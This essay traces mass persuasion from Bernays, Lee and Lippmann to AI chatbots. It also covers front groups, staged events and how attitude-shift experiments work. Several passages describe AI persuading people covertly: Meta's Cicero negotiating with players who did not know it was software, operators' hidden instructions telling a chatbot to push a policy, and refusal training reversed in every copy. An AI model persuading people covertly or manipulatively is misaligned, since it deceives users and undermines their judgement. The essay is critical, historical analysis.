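# Mass persuasion from Bernays-style marketing to conversational AI

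## Propaganda, public relations and persuasive AI: the background

Mass persuasion is the organised attempt to change what large numbers of people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Churches and kings practised it for centuries. In the early twentieth century, above all in the United States, it became a paid occupation with handbooks and eventually a university course. Press agents, public relations advisers, advertising agencies and wartime governments all did the work. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, widely available software has also been able to answer one listener's objections in ordinary conversation, which used to require a person. Persuasion by software is hard to compare with the older trade, partly because the people who practised that trade wrote much of its history.

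### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. It is debatable whether the persuader has to intend the change. In *Artificial Influence*, an early survey of the subject, Burtell and Woodside (2023) grant that persuasion usually requires intent, but they define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. One of their examples shows why they leave intent out of the definition. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check its conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language, and he became convinced that the model was sentient, which nobody at Google had wanted. Manipulation, as a working definition, is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, so that they cannot readily weigh it.

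The commercial terms overlap, and people in the trade use them loosely. Marketing is the broadest and covers the choice of product, price and place of sale as well as the messages. In advertising, a seller buys space or time for a message, usually under the seller's own name. Public relations is paid work to shape how the public sees a client, mostly through news, events and other people's endorsements. Newspaper readers can usually recognise an advertisement but are much less likely to recognise a news story that somebody arranged. In *Propaganda*, Bernays (1928) reviewed the front page of one day's New York Times and classed four of its eight important stories as propaganda, including a State Department release on China and a report by Herbert Hoover on American living standards. He thought the casual reader took all four for spontaneous events.

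Propaganda is organised mass communication meant to advance the sender's cause, so a campaign against tuberculosis counts as propaganda. Edward Bernays, a New York publicist, used the word neutrally. He thought propaganda was good or bad depending on the merit of the cause and the correctness of the information. He also used "manipulation" without disapproval, and in the first sentence of his book he called it an important element in democratic society. Most later writers use both words as accusations.

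"Propaganda" began as a church term. In 1622 Pope Gregory XV set up a commission of cardinals, the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, to spread Catholicism abroad, and Urban VIII later added a college to train priests for the missions. According to the American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a wartime discussion pamphlet, the word came into common use in America only in 1914. The Christian Science Monitor's *How 'propaganda' lost its good name* notes that its political sense was not pejorative at first, and people on all sides in both world wars openly called their own leaflets and posters propaganda. But the First World War also damaged the word's reputation, and Bernays quotes a complaint in Scientific American that it had taken on a "decidedly sinister complexion" during those years. He wanted to restore its good name, but Mostegel (2019), in *Edward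 Bernays*, points out that he left it out of his job title and called himself "counsel on public relations".

### Press agents, Ivy Lee and the First World War

Around 1900, press agents got shows and performers into the papers. Corporations began using them when they came under public attack. Gehl and Lawson's *Masters of Crowds* describes how reforming journalists, the "muckrakers", used the new national press to attack business abuses, and how corporations, the railroads in particular, hired publicists to plant friendlier stories. Much of this early work was clumsy enough to make the backlash worse. Bernays traced the origin of the public relations adviser to the insurance scandals of the same years. His model was the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, which responded to public hostility by changing some of what it did as well as what it told people, including giving towns health surveys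 and individuals health advice.

Ivy Lee, later Bernays's great rival, gave corporate publicity a more disciplined form. He thought crowds would follow demagogues if the nation's established leaders did not lead them. He aimed to give the public so many good facts that people would not magnify the bad ones. He could do this without lying, by choosing which facts to present, and he was open about the latitude this gave him. In a 1916 speech to railroad executives, cited in *Semantic Tyranny* (Jansen, 2013), he said that any attempt to state an absolute fact was merely one's own interpretation of the facts.

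When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information and put the journalist George Creel in charge. The committee used print, posters, film and thousands of volunteer speakers. Bernays later called the success of the wartime effort astounding. He wrote that the government and patriotic societies appealed to the individual through every available channel and also recruited the "key men" of churches, lodges, businesses and local groups, whose members were used to taking their opinions from these men.

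That verdict needs some caution because representative opinion polls did not exist in 1917, so nobody could compare what Americans thought before and after. The government was also censoring the press and prosecuting dissenters, and people who kept quiet for fear of prison could appear to agree. Bernays's part was small. Mostegel describes him as a former Broadway press agent in his mid-twenties with a lowly position, though he did go to the Paris peace negotiations in Creel's large entourage. Decades later, he recalled concluding that what worked for war could work for peace.

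### Lippmann's theory of public opinion

Walter Lippmann (1889–1974), a founding editor of The New Republic magazine, drew almost the opposite lesson. He too had served in the war, as an army intelligence captain. He wrote leaflets urging German and Austrian soldiers to surrender and interviewed prisoners to find out whether such propaganda worked. He came home disillusioned with Wilson and spent the next years asking how a democracy could have gone along with so much censorship and managed news, a question he answered in *Public Opinion* (1922).

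*The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of Lippmann's 1922 book, begins with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. No telegraph cable reached it, and the mail steamer called every sixty days. When the steamer came in September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. They had gone on treating one another as neighbours during that time because they were acting on an outdated picture of the world.

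Lippmann thought everybody is in this position about most public affairs, because modern societies are too large and complicated to observe directly, citizens have jobs and families and little attention to spare, and the news that reaches them is faulty. People fill the gaps with stereotypes, a word Lippmann brought into social science for the simplified pictures they hold in advance. They therefore tend to see what they expect and overlook what contradicts it. The result is a "pseudo-environment", a partly fictional world that stands between a person and the real one. Some of it comes from custom and some from people who are paid to create it.

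Lippmann argued that press agents exist because many of the things reporters cover are not formally recorded. Reporters are accurate about births, bank clearances or imports because some office records them, but unreliable about motives, states of mind or private profits, where someone has to choose which facts and impressions to report. Any organised group would rather make that choice itself than leave it to a reporter, so it hires a press agent. Lippmann called this person a "censor and propagandist", responsible only to the employer. He used the phrase "manufacture of consent" to criticise the practice, and as a remedy he proposed independent research bodies that would supply governments, businesses and newspapers with disinterested information.

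Readers easily miss that this theory implies a limit on the propagandist's power. If people filter everything through the stereotypes they already have, they also filter propaganda, and in a mixed society they will filter it in different ways. Jansen concludes that newspapers cannot drill the public mind in the way Bernays and others sometimes described.

### Bernays and his sources

Bernays (1891–1995) grew up in New York, where his parents had brought him from Vienna as a baby. His mother was Sigmund Freud's sister, and his father was the brother of Freud's wife. He took a degree in agriculture, went into journalism and then theatre publicity, and after the First World War built up a public relations firm with Doris Fleischman, whom he married in 1922. According to their daughter Anne, Fleischman did much of the firm's work. In the foreword to his first book, *Crystallizing Public Opinion*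 (1923), Bernays wrote that the profession had risen in a few years from "circus agent stunts" to an important position in the conduct of world affairs. That year he also taught the first course anywhere on public relations, at New York University.

He took his psychology from other people, and mostly in the form of working rules:

- From Gustave Le Bon, a French writer on crowds, he took the idea that a group has impulses, habits and emotions in place of thoughts, and that its first impulse is usually to follow a trusted leader.
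- Wilfred Trotter, the English author of a book on herd instinct, gave him the claim that this holds even when nobody else is present. A man alone in his room with the curtains drawn still feels himself a member of the herd.
- From Freud he took hidden motives. A man who thinks he wants a car for transport may want it as proof of his success, so the persuader should not rely on the reasons that customers give.
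- From Lippmann he took the stereotype, and turned an obstacle to clear thinking into a tool.

One of his examples shows how the last of these might work. During the war, the British public criticised "evacuation hospitals" for their cursory treatment of the wounded. The authorities renamed them "evacuation posts", and he wrote that the criticism vanished because nobody expects long and careful nursing from a post. The story is plausible, but Bernays offered no evidence for it beyond his own word.

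The four sources are not very compatible. Lippmann had rejected instinct theory years before and dismissed Le Bon's idea of a collective mind. He also thought psychoanalysis was the wrong tool for studying public opinion, because it assumes that the real environment is known and only the patient is poorly adjusted to it. Jansen checked every use of Lippmann in the 1923 book and found that Bernays had made up a quotation and had cut off a passage on press agents just before Lippmann attacked them. In later life Bernays liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he the practice. The only surviving record of contact between them is a short correspondence in 1919, in which Bernays asked for help with a campaign for Lithuanian independence and Lippmann declined.

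Bernays's claims for his method were sometimes more modest than its reputation. He wrote in *Propaganda* that regimenting the masses without their knowledge was possible "at least up to a certain point and within certain limits", that there must always be a wide margin of error, and that propaganda could never be an exact science. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), he defined the title phrase as action based on thorough knowledge of a situation, scientific principles and tried practices to get people to support ideas and programmes. He defended this as an exercise of free speech. He also argued that because the average American adult had only six years of schooling, leaders often could not wait for the public to understand an issue. These arguments are in tension, because freedom to persuade is easiest to defend where the audience can judge what it hears. Bernays did recommend education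 alongside persuasion, and he conceded that demagogues could use the same techniques as successfully.

Bernays's influence is difficult to establish because so many of the stories about it come from him. The best known concerns a 1929 march of women smoking in New York. Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays’s 1929 “Torches of Freedom” march*, checked the newspapers and found significant coverage but much less celebration than Bernays claimed. She concluded that the idea of a press taken in by the event is a "Bernays-driven myth". The report that Joseph Goebbels used Bernays's first book against the Jews of Germany comes from Bernays's own memoirs, where he credits it to a newspaper correspondent, but an overview in The Conversation repeats it as fact. Even his critics could add to his reputation. The same overview quotes the judge Felix Frankfurter, who warned President Franklin Roosevelt about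 Bernays and his colleagues as "professional poisoners of the public mind". The historian Stuart Ewen, who interviewed Bernays in 1990, realised only afterwards that Bernays had orchestrated the whole visit. Bernays's books are therefore good evidence of the techniques publicists tried, but poor evidence of their effects.

### From television to chatbots

In 1947 Bernays counted almost 1,800 daily newspapers, about 2,000 radio stations and 60 million radio sets in the United States. Television spread over the next decade and let advertisers show moving pictures in people's homes. Agencies also hired psychologists to interview consumers about motives they would not volunteer in a survey, a practice that the journalist Vance Packard attacked in his best-seller *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). Advertisers could sort their audience to some extent with direct mail, but everyone who watched the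 same broadcast saw the same advertisement.

From the mid-1990s, web advertising let sellers see whether a person who saw an advertisement clicked on it, bought something or did nothing, and let software use those records to choose a different advertisement for each person. Recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos or posts a user sees first, work in a similar way. Their operators often tune them to increase measures such as time spent on the service. Burtell and Woodside put world spending on all kinds of advertising in 2021 at over $700 billion, about 0.75 per cent of world economic output.

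Unlike a targeted advertisement, a chatbot can answer questions, and some were doing so on a large scale well before ChatGPT. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, had reached 660 million users by 2020, and its makers designed it to keep each conversation going for as many turns as possible. In 2022 Meta showed that a program could also persuade people in pursuit of a goal. Its system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private. Cicero predicted what the other players intended and tailored its messages to those predictions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that they had been playing against software.

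Today's chatbots are built on large language models, programs that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. Developers have the program predict the next piece of a passage and adjust its internal numbers when the prediction is off, until it can continue almost any text plausibly. At that stage it may still follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training makes it an assistant. People write good answers for it to imitate, then compare its own answers in pairs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This can change its behaviour considerably. Burtell and Woodside report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, went from about 29 to 59 per cent on a test of truthful answering after such training. Whoever runs the chatbot then adds written instructions, which the user normally does not see. These can tell it to help with tax forms, or to persuade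 the user to back a certain policy, and can supply arguments and personal details to use. Developers can also train for persuasion directly, by rewarding answers that change people's minds.

On 24 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it outdid people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post with a count of 3.7 million views. In a 2025 podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover. The 2023 post did not specify which human persuaders AI would have to outdo. An agency with a large budget and a year to work would be harder to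 outdo than a volunteer on a doorstep.

### What an attitude shift measures

Researchers do have a standard way to put a number on a single conversation. They recruit volunteers and ask each one how far they agree with a statement, for example that the government should build more nuclear power stations, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then divide the volunteers at random. One group talks to the persuading chatbot, while the control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, or reads nothing at all. Everyone answers the question again, and the researchers subtract:

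attitude shift = average agreement in the persuaded group − average agreement in the control group

As an invented example, suppose both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 51. The attitude shift is 7 points, since the persuaded group would have risen 1 point anyway, perhaps because of something in the news or because people answer differently the second time. Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a chatbot about nuclear power may differ from those who don't. The control group does less to correct for people answering to please the researchers. Someone who has just heard one side argued at length may guess which answer the researchers hope for, while a volunteer who chatted about gardening has no such hint.

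Group size also affects how small a shift an experiment can detect. If individual answers typically vary by about 30 points around the average (their standard deviation) and each group has 500 people, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 30 × √(2/500), or about 1.9 points. A true shift of 2 points would be hard to tell from chance, but a shift of 7 would be clear.

An average shift also doesn't show how much each person moved. Seven points could mean that everyone moved by 7, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. A volunteer can also go from 50 to 57 on an agreement scale and still vote the same way. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, add that people may appear persuaded at first without any lasting change in what they do. To check how long a shift lasts, researchers have to ask both groups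 the same question again some weeks later.

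## The argument that marketing organisations were already persuasion machines

Experiments on attitude change usually involve one persuader and one listener. In advertising agencies and wartime information committees, hundreds of people each did a small part of the persuading, and many of them never met the audience. Some writers conclude that these organisations were already machines for persuasion, and that persuasive AI is a newer version of the same thing. A century of advertising and propaganda is much stronger evidence about what AI will do if this is literally true than if it is only a figure of speech.

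### The premises

No single author sets the whole argument out. Put together from several of them, it runs as follows:

1. A persuasion machine is any organisation or device that takes a goal and information about an audience and routinely produces messages to change that audience's behaviour. The definition covers the job, and leaves open whether people, software or a mixture of the two do it.
2. An organisation does this job routinely if it meets five conditions. Somebody other than the workers sets the goal. The organisation has a model of its audience. The work follows routines that any trained worker can carry out. Results come back and change what the organisation does next. And it works on a scale that no individual could manage.
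3. The marketing organisations of the twentieth century met all five conditions.
4. They were therefore persuasion machines, with people for most of their parts.
5. Many of them were at work before computers existed, so automated persuasion is older than the computer.

Cases that fail a condition help clarify it. A preacher who writes his own sermons and believes them sets his own goal, and will probably stop if he loses his faith. A gifted salesman who can't explain how he sells has no routine to pass on. Leaflets dropped over enemy lines bring no feedback unless somebody questions prisoners about them, as Lippmann did.

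Marketing organisations met the conditions to different degrees, so whether premise 3 holds depends on which ones it refers to. A large company that gave its sales staff a script and counted the replies to coupons in its advertisements comes close to meeting all five. Bernays's firm is a weaker case, because much depended on Bernays's own ideas. The Committee on Public Information had a goal set from above and operated at enormous scale, but it received very little feedback. The definition also covers much older bodies, such as the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, so marketing organisations were not the first persuasion machines.

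Premise 5 uses "automated" in a loose sense. The word normally means that a device does the work in place of people, but here it can only mean that the work no longer depends on any particular person's judgement or conviction. A script that thousands of employees follow meets this looser standard, although somebody still has to hire, train and pay them. The premises therefore support the claim that persuasion became routine before computers arrived, but they don't show what happens when persuasion no longer requires paying all those employees.

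### How much of the economy is persuasion

Scale is the condition with the best-known estimate. In 1995 the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated that persuasion made up about a quarter of the gross domestic product of the United States. They picked out 21 of some 250 occupations and guessed how much of the work in each consists of changing minds. They counted four occupations in full, nine at three quarters, six at a half and the remaining two at less. They then multiplied each occupation's share of the workforce by its weight and added up the results, which came to 26 per cent for 1993. In the Australian Treasury's 2013 paper *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, Gerry Antioch called this a "striking guesstimate" and raised it to 30 per cent.

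McCloskey's estimate that persuasion earns a quarter of national income is much too broad to measure marketing, because it includes the work of managers, teachers, police and lawyers. Burtell and Woodside's figure for advertising's share of world output is only about a thirty-fifth as large, though the two figures come from different years and one covers only the United States. A teacher who persuades a class to try long division has no client and isn't working from market research. The estimate is better evidence that persuasion has taken an enormous amount of human labour.

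### Where the ideas come from

The idea that people can be parts of a machine goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers instead of as responsible human beings, they are parts of a machine even though they are alive. He was protesting against this practice in government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, and his worry was about who makes decisions. Wiener supplies premise 1, and later writers applied it to advertising.

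In 2017 the science fiction writer Charles Stross applied a similar idea to companies in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting people register a company for a fee. Each has an official purpose, such as making cars or selling life insurance, but all must bring in revenue or fail. In his account, a company keeps an employee only as long as software can't do the task more efficiently, and can replace one employee with another much as a body replaces its cells.

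Advertising was one of Stross's main examples. The industry tries to hold as much of people's attention as it can, but a week has only 168 hours. Some advertisements also reach people who have no use for the product, such as one for dog biscuits shown to Stross, who has a cat. Advertisers therefore need to know who people are and what interests them. Stross called this developing a "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others think and want.

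When a listener asked Stross whether he meant the comparison literally, he answered "almost literally" and brought up the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, so well that people outside assume a Chinese speaker is inside. Searle concluded that following rules is not the same as understanding. Stross used the story to argue instead that it hardly matters to the people outside whether software or a person follows the rules. Searle's conclusion does little to weaken the argument about marketing, because the definition of a persuasion machine doesn't require understanding. A telephone salesman can sell pensions to some customers by reading out a script he doesn't understand.

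Around 2020, contributors to online forums on AI risk noted that political campaigns and advertisers already used focus groups and comparative tests, and some expected persuasive software to improve on these gradually. One reason was that software could learn constantly from a whole population's feedback, while past propagandists had to wait for slow and noisy signals. One commenter thought that Facebook's ranking of posts was already a powerful persuasion tool, since it persuades people to keep reading Facebook.

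The journalist Phil Cain came closest to the full argument in *We already treat machines like people* (2023), written a few months after ChatGPT's release. He described branding and public relations as "charming chatbots attached to profit machines". He argued that people bond easily with anything that seems to have a personality, and that corporations pay some of their employees to supply one. He also predicted that no chatbot would ever come close to mimicking what a human brain produces, which now looks wrong, at least for written conversation.

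The list of five conditions is a reconstruction, and none of these writers sets it out. Stross describes the outside goal, the replaceable workers and the model of the audience, and forum participants stress feedback.

### Two opposite conclusions

People who accept the likeness disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that AI persuasion is nothing new and that societies will cope. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues similarly about AI in general. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good, and therefore expects intelligent machines to be less than a nightmare. The AI researcher Katja Grace has likewise treated the record of corporations as a reason to doubt the usual argument that AI is dangerous. A reply to her, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that the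 American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, so we should look at the record of governments instead. This matters considerably for persuasion because governments, unlike companies, can censor the press and prosecute their critics.

One participant in the forum debates asked whether people have already adapted, because most people treat arguments as a security risk. On this view, someone who hears a clever argument from a stranger suspects a trick, dismisses the argument without examining it, and looks for signs that the speaker is on their side. If this conjecture is right, the habit would also make a persuasive chatbot less effective, at least one that argued openly. But it would make people harder to reach with good arguments too, and leave them exposed to anyone who could pass for a friend. The wartime campaigns that worked through "key men" already exploited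 this weakness.

Stross comes closest to the opposite conclusion, that persuasion by people did lasting harm and that AI removes the limits on it. He traced much of the political anger of the 2010s to a decision in about 1995 to pay for the public web with advertising. Companies then tuned what they showed people to hold their attention, and outrage worked at least as well as pleasure. He thought regulators helped little because some came from the industries they supervised and others acted too late. European rules on cookie notices, for example, appeared in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors. Wiener had complained in 1950 that industrialists told everyone a new technology was none of the government's business. Stross expected fast software to escape regulation altogether.

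He gave little evidence for the harm, and no measurements of how far the advertising-funded web had changed anybody's politics. He also repeated as fact that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica could work out people's affiliations with 99.9 per cent precision. Such claims benefit firms that sell persuasion, as they benefited Bernays.

The likeness between companies and AI does not by itself show that superintelligent AI is imaginary. Scott Alexander (2018), a psychiatrist and blogger, made this argument in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, responding to an essay in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called superintelligent AI a disguised picture of unchecked capitalism. Alexander agreed that companies and AIs may both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. For example, Facebook's employees know that users enjoy seeing friends offline,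 but the company has no incentive to act on it. But fusion power stations resemble stars, he wrote, and it would be odd to infer from this that nobody will ever build one. A reader replied, with some justification, that Chiang's essay was really about capitalism and did not argue against AI being dangerous.

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises two arguments. The first is that superintelligent AI is no more dangerous than corporations because corporations are a precedent for it. He replies that the same reasoning would prove a supernova harmless. The second is that corporations are the real danger, which he says changes the subject unless somebody has already shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. The dispute over persuasion therefore depends on what limited the human organisations and whether the same things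 limit software.

### A crowd is not a bigger mind

Companies far outdo individuals at some tasks but barely at others. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, Arbital notes, because people can work on the parts side by side. Chess can't be divided up this way, and Garry Kasparov won a game against a large online team that voted on its moves. Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* suggests that business strategy is similar, and that companies that outsmart their competitors usually do so because they have a few unusually clever decision-makers. Adding people doesn't increase speed much either. No number of them could program an operating system in one minute, as *Are corporations superintelligent* points out.

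The argument that marketing organisations were already persuasion machines depends on their persuading noticeably better than their best members, though they needn't be superintelligent. If persuasion were like chess, where a large team plays hardly better than its strongest player, there would be little point in calling an agency of a thousand people a machine, because it would persuade hardly better than its best copywriter.

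Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives part of an answer. He studies a persuader who chooses which facts to report, much as Ivy Lee did for the railroads. The persuader has a collection of facts, a claim E and a threshold p. The problem is to decide whether some selection R of the facts would raise a listener's belief in the claim to the threshold:

P(E | R) ≥ p

The left side is the probability a rational listener assigns to E after hearing the facts in R. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible selections, so 20 facts give about a million and 30 give about a billion. Judging the facts one at a time doesn't work, because each can change what the others mean. For example, a low price can make a used car look like a bargain until the buyer hears that it has had three owners in a year.

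Wojtowicz proved that the problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but they know of no method that always finds one quickly, and most believe none exists. Wojtowicz suggests this is one reason law, strategic communication and similar trades have needed so many skilled people. It may also explain why audiences accept arguments from others that they could in principle have put together themselves. The proof concerns the worst case, and he grants that picking favourable examples is sometimes easy.

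An agency can easily divide a search like this among its copywriters, who try different selections of facts, and keep whichever selection works best. Hiring more copywriters has limited benefit, because each extra fact doubles the number of possible selections. Doubling the staff lets a complete search cover only one more fact, so both people and software have to rely on shortcuts.

Conversation is closer to chess. A salesman on a doorstep has seconds to answer an objection, and a thousand colleagues at head office can help him only through what they wrote down beforehand. A commenter on the article about superintelligent corporations replied that ordinary people, if cleverly organised, could emulate a greater mind. A sales script does this in a small way by giving an average salesman the answers that the best ones found, but it fails when a customer raises something new. Human organisations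 were therefore good at preparing messages but weak at replying to individuals. A language model can do both, which is a bigger change than the five premises suggest.

### Staff who refuse and rivals who compete

Organisations are unreliable as machines because the people in them get tired, quarrel, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble. Even tobacco companies, which Arbital says behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, consist of people who would balk at some things. Companies are also good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up, according to the forum post *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). This weakens feedback, since the sales staff at the bottom are the first to hear what customers object to.

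Stross's account suggests that a company can replace employees who tire, refuse or leak. Replacing them deals with tiredness and most refusals, but it doesn't undo a leak, because the newspapers already have the information. It also works only while enough people are willing to take the job, so a campaign that disgusts nearly everyone remains hard to staff.

Even where the objection succeeds, it gives little reassurance about AI, because software may better meet the conditions that human organisations met imperfectly. No agency can copy its best salesman. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* observes that a fence can control where people go because, unlike computers, they have no division between hardware and software. A developer can still train a language model to refuse some requests, but can also reverse that training in every copy, whereas an agency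 has to win over its reluctant employees one by one.

Persuaders also counteract each other. Arbital stresses that companies operate among rivals of equal size, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public, all made up of people who think at the same speed. If two soap makers advertise equally well, their market shares may not change. If every party and every brand had persuasive AI, its effects might cancel out in the same way.

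Persuaders cancel each other out only where they want different things. Two cigarette makers may neutralise each other's claims about which brand is better, but both gain if more people smoke. Even when their efforts cancel out, they take up some of the public's 168 hours a week. Whether persuasion cancels out also depends on how evenly the tools spread. Some of the forum writers expected large movements to have more money and data to build better tools, which would leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. Others doubted that AI was the main issue, because some values have always been easier to spread than others, whatever the technology.

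Arbital's concern is an AI so far ahead that it has no real rivals. Such a system might think much faster than people, run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and use tactics no human has imagined. Nothing in the history of marketing resembles this, so that history offers very little guidance about it. The history is more useful for understanding systems like today's chatbots, which competing companies sell and people can still switch off.

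### Five tests for comparing persuaders

Since organisations meet the five conditions to different degrees, it makes more sense to use them as tests than to argue over what counts as a machine. They turn into questions about any persuader, human or software:

- Who sets the goal, and can whoever does the work refuse it?
- What does the persuader know about the audience, and does this extend to the individual listener or stop at the group?
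- How much of the work can a newly trained employee, or a fresh copy of a program, do to the same standard? Answering an unexpected objection is a harder case than delivering a prepared speech.
- How soon do results come back, and do they show that people changed their minds or only that they paid attention?
- How many people can the persuader reach for a given sum, and how many of them listen?

A persuader can do well on all five and still change very few minds. An agency may have a clear goal, good research, trained staff, prompt sales figures and a national audience, and still spend years on advertisements that persuade almost nobody.

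## How Bernays's campaigns worked: staged events and borrowed authority

Bernays preferred to have doctors, artists or society hostesses do something that newspapers would report, rather than address the public in his client's name. Readers were left to draw the conclusion his client wanted. He explained how to plan such campaigns in his 1947 essay "The Engineering of Consent", and four of his best-known campaigns closely fit the method it describes.

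### The steps of a campaign

Bernays compared the publicist to a civil engineer, who studies the site before building a bridge. The publicist first adds up the money, staff and time available and reads up on the subject. Bernays's basic library included newspaper directories, the telephone book and the World Almanac, which listed thousands of American associations. The work then goes roughly as follows:

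1. Research the public. The publicist uses interviews, questionnaires and polls to find out what people think, what they are ready to do and whom they listen to. Bernays wanted to know whether they got their ideas from bartenders, waitresses, the comic strip Little Orphan Annie or the editorial page of the New York Times.
2. Set the goal. It should be exact, like the sum and the deadline of a Red Cross appeal, and the publicist changes it if the research shows that it is out of reach.
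3. Find the group leaders. Bernays saw society as a loose collection of unions, churches, professions and clubs. By interviewing their leaders he learned what they thought, and also which of them might campaign on their own account.
4. Choose the theme and a symbol for it. The theme has to appeal to a motive that people already have.
5. Stage the event. A staged event is something arranged so that the press will report it as news. Bernays's test was whether it "juts out of the pattern of routine".
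6. Time it. He warned that an action could fall flat if it came a single day late.
7. Let the press carry it. Far more people read about an event than attend it, and group leaders can follow it with smaller events of their own.

The plan has no step for finding out afterwards whether anybody changed their mind. *Engineering of Consent* (Bernays, 1955), a book he produced with seven other practitioners, goes through the steps again and also ends with tactics. A publicist who followed this plan learned a good deal about the audience beforehand but very little afterwards, because newspaper cuttings did not show whether the coverage had sold anything.

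### Why he changed customs instead of asking for the sale

Bernays thought the usual advertisement, such as one telling readers to buy a certain brand of rubber heels at once, attacked sales resistance head-on. His main example was a piano maker, whose advertisement for a cheap, long-lasting piano would have to compete with other makers' claims and with cars and radios for buyers' money. Bernays believed people bought cars largely because everyone around them did, so he would try to change the custom.

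To sell pianos, Bernays suggested an exhibition of music rooms by famous decorators, which a well-known violinist, an artist and a society leader would open. He expected leading architects to then draw music rooms into their plans, and lesser architects to copy them. A family with an empty music room would naturally think of buying a piano, and the head of the household, with no sales pitch to resist, would believe that it was "his own idea".

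The piano campaign was hypothetical, but Bernays (1928) presented several others as real in *Manipulating Public Opinion*. Plain felt hats were ruining the makers of large trimmed ones, so he put on a fashion show in New York at which beautiful women wore the trimmed hats and committees of artists and fashion editors approved them. For the velvet makers, he started in Paris, where the fashion originated. An agent there persuaded dress designers to use velvet and aristocrats to wear it, and American buyers then found it in the designers' showrooms.

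As evidence that the hat show had worked, Bernays reported that business picked up within ten days and that one manufacturer, who had sold no large trimmed hats before the show, sold thousands after it. He was inconsistent about how much such evidence could prove. In the same article he wrote that the wider results of a civil rights conference he had publicised in Atlanta were hard to measure, but then wrote that it had evidently helped to reduce lynching.

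The method also had limits. Bernays wrote that leaders will lend their authority to a campaign only if it serves their own interests. Teachers and sculptors supported his soap-carving contests for Ivory soap because they wanted children to make art, and entries rose from about 500 in the first national contest to more than 4,000 in the fourth. Sometimes the client had to change the product. Orthodox Jews would not buy one vegetable shortening until its manufacturer altered it to meet their dietary laws, after which religious authorities approved it. Bernays also thought no publicist could get a whole generation of women back into long skirts, though fashion leaders might persuade them to wear evening dresses that were long at the back.

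### Third-party endorsement and front groups

Third-party endorsement is support from someone who appears independent of whoever benefits. It is useful because most people can't check a claim about health or art themselves, so they judge the person making it. A doctor, unlike a meat packer, has no obvious reason to praise bacon.

When no suitable organization existed to endorse a project, Bernays could create one. In 1913, he wanted to put on *Damaged Goods*, a play about syphilis that the police might have closed, so he set up a "Sociological Fund" in the name of a medical journal and collected endorsements from prominent people, including John D. Rockefeller Jr. and Franklin Roosevelt. The play opened to a full house. Its leading actor, Richard Bennett, then took the rights and told Bernays he no longer needed the fund.

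Such a body is now called a front group, an organisation that looks independent but serves an undeclared sponsor. The fund was a mild case, because its supporters may well have wanted a franker discussion of venereal disease. It was misleading because a public health body seemed to have chosen the play, when the play's producers had created the fund. In a 1959 interview, Bernays still recommended such committees as the best way to show that many parts of society supported an idea.

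### Physicians and the bacon breakfast

In the 1920s the Beech-Nut Packing Company hired Bernays to help it sell more bacon, according to Edible San Luis Obispo's *Eggs and Bacon*. He sought to persuade Americans to eat a heavier breakfast, with physicians as the group leaders. Bernays later recalled asking one doctor whether a heavy breakfast was healthier than a light one. The doctor said it was, and agreed to write to 5,000 colleagues, unpaid, to ask whether they thought so too. In a museum interview quoted in CHIBE's *The scientists who shape what and how we eat*, Bernays said that about 4,500 answered and all agreed.

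Newspapers reported that 4,500 physicians were urging Americans to eat heavy breakfasts, along with the suggestion that bacon and eggs made a good one. Readers weren't told that a meat packer had prompted the question put to the doctors. By Bernays's account, the first doctor consulted knew the purpose, but it is unclear whether the other 5,000 did.

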